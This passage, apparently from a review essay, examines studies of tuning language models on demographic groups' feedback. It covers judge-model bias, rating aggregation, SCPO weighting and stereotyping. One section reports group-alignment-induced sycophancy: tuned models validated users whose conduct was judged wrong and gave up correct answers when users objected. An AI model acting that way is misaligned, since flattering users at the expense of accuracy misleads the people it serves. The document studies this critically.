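Ali and colleagues then tuned seven language models on each group's feedback. Emotional awareness was 5.0 percentage points higher after tuning on liberals' feedback than on conservatives', and 4.7 points higher after tuning on White participants' feedback than on Black participants'. Toxicity was 3.4 points lower with women's feedback than with men's. These differences had the same direction in all seven models, so training noise probably doesn't explain them. But all seven were tuned on feedback from the same people,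 including only 138 Black participants, so another sample might give different results.

### Whether the outcome measures are neutral

These differences don't show that one group's feedback is better. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored all the replies using a single definition of toxicity. If its standard is closer to women's than to men's, a chatbot tuned on women's feedback will look less toxic for that reason alone.

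The results for emotional awareness fit this explanation. Black and conservative participants were more likely to call a reply emotionally aware, and the models tuned on their feedback scored lower. Training on more generous ratings rewards replies that a stricter judge would reject, so the lower scores don't show that these participants wanted less empathy.

Ali and colleagues checked the judge against two human experts on 50 replies and found 85% agreement. Random errors would mostly cancel out over many replies, but a consistent bias toward one group's standard would not, and a small bias could produce differences of 3 to 5 points.

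A developer who took the scores at face value and cared only about these two measures would do best to ignore men, conservatives and Black people. A fairer test would have members of every group rate replies from every tuned model without knowing which model wrote them. If men and women both found the women's model less toxic, that would be a reason to prefer it. If each group preferred its own model, the original comparison mostly measured which group the judge agreed with.

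### What preserving disagreement achieved

Ali and colleagues conclude from a separate experiment that disagreement contains a useful safety signal. They tuned models on everyone's toxicity ratings but varied how they combined the ratings for each reply. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity (0–1 scale) | Ratings left for training |
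|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average for each reply | 0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 | 1,761 |
| One participant's rating | 0.146 | 1,761 |
| Unanimous replies only | 0.039 | About 260 |

Keeping every rating worked 53% better than taking a majority vote. Averaging did nearly as well, even though it replaces differing ratings with one number, so the benefit may not come from preserving disagreement.

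The majority vote probably did poorly partly because most replies had only two or three raters. They often all gave different ratings on the five-point scale, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. In those cases the "majority" was one person's rating, which would explain why the two methods performed almost equally. The weak result for unanimous replies may be due only to the small amount of data.

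The experiment is a good argument against majority votes among three people. It provides little evidence about how to treat groups, because every version pooled them.

### Side effects of aligning a model to a group

Tuning a chatbot to match a group's opinions can change how it behaves on unrelated questions. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* reports on four language models tuned to 13 American demographic groups, using each group's most popular answers to survey questions. The researchers then measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. The test questions did not indicate the user's group.

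In one test, the models replied to people whose behaviour other Reddit users had judged wrong. Models tuned on Democrats' answers validated these people more than before tuning, and models tuned on Republicans' answers validated them less, by about the same amount. The Republican shift appeared in all four language models and the Democratic one in three. The Democratic versions also gave up fewer correct answers when a user objected. A single sycophancy score would hide much of this, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

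Tuning improved every group's match with its own model, but the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups widened for all five attributes, clearly so for politics, gender and marital status. Democrats started ahead and roughly doubled their lead over Republicans. Women started behind men but gained about three times as much and overtook them.

Some of these changes may not be changes in sycophancy. A model that has learned one group's views about family duty may judge a family dispute differently without flattering anyone. Only three of the seven measures differed between groups by more than chance would explain. The researchers trained each model only once and used no randomly formed groups for comparison. Still, a developer who offers group models should test each one for changes in honesty as well as agreement with the group.

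### Reducing the weight of unusual preferences

SCPO, the method used for Oh and colleagues' country models, gives little weight to choices that strongly contradict the global reward model. This could bring back the majority's view in a model meant to represent a minority. The weighted models' lower accuracy on choices that contradicted the global model gives this concern some support.

Oh and colleagues give two reasons for the weighting. They don't want cultural alignment to become a way of entrenching harmful content, and they think that a choice is more likely to be a mistake if it contradicts a strong consensus. The second argument can be made precise. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of choices are random guesses, and a careful member of the group would choose this answer with probability $p$. The probability that the choice was careful is then

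$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon/2}.$$

If a fifth of choices are guesses, the probability that a choice reflects a real preference is 76% for $p = 0.4$ and 29% for $p = 0.05$. An unpopular choice is therefore more likely to be a guess, but $p$ should describe the group's own preferences, and SCPO uses the global model's prediction instead. If 90% of the group want the answer, the probability is 88%, however unpopular the answer is elsewhere. The argument works only to the extent that the group agrees with the majority, which is what is in dispute.

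The global model can also be wrong. A Canadian participant asked how to start learning Japanese at an advanced age. One answer offered encouragement, and in the other the chatbot said it was 58 and had always wanted to learn a language. The participant preferred the encouraging answer, but the global model scored it −1.5 and the other 4.75. With $\beta = 1$, the participant's choice would get a weight of only 0.002.

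Oh and colleagues also tried the opposite, giving extra weight to the choices that most contradicted the global model. If these choices reflected widely shared national values, the extra weight should have improved predictions for other people from the same country. Instead, average accuracy fell from 62.1% with plain fine-tuning to 56.6%. This supports their suspicion that many extreme disagreements are noise, but the test isn't decisive because a few pairs can dominate the training. The Japanese example would count more than 500 times as much as an ordinary pair.

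New Zealand was an exception in their other tests. Its model did best with the weakest weighting they tried, and they suggest that stronger weighting may discard useful information in New Zealand's case.

The weighting is a poor safeguard against harmful content, because it depends only on disagreement with the global model. A prejudice that is also present in the global model keeps its full weight. It would be fairer to write down what counts as harmful and apply the same rule to every group, including the majority. To deal with mistakes, a developer could ask several members of the group to judge the same answers. A choice that most of them make is unlikely to be a mistake, even if people outside the group disagree.

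### Whether group models stereotype people

The most basic objection to group models is that they treat people as examples of a category. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that two members of the same group can experience the same reply very differently, and that personalising by identity can turn some members' preferences into a standard for all. The most powerful members may set that standard, and members of oppressed groups sometimes marginalise one another.

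Some evidence suggests that AI systems flatten differences within groups in this way. *Alignment by Stereotyping* reports that all seven language models tested gave answers closer to the group's average when given a person's demographic profile. Wu and colleagues reduced the error in estimating demographic groups' real survey answers by 30% by generating several viewpoints for each group instead of one. Both studies used simulated opinions, but a group reward model also represents everyone in the group with one set of scores.

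Replacing group models with individual ones would make a shared disadvantage harder to see. Suppose a developer gives 1,000 people personal reward models. The models predict 76% of choices correctly for 900 of them, but only 56% for the other 100, who belong to a religious minority. Average accuracy is 74%, which looks fine. Each member of the minority notices only that their own chatbot is rather poor, and nobody can see the pattern without comparing groups. Oh and colleagues make the related point that aligning models to individual users doesn't establish that groups are treated evenly.

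Group models therefore seem better suited to finding unequal treatment than to deciding what an individual should get. If a group model shows that a chatbot serves Muslims badly, the developer has a reason to improve it, but that doesn't justify giving every Muslim user a "Muslim" chatbot. Users can say what they want, and their choices should override any guess based on their group.

Even for auditing, the group should have a chance to correct how the model represents its values. A developer could show the model's most distinctive preferences to members who didn't supply any of the training data and ask whether they recognise them as the group's. If members disagree, the developer should report the disagreement instead of presenting the model's preferences as those of the whole group.
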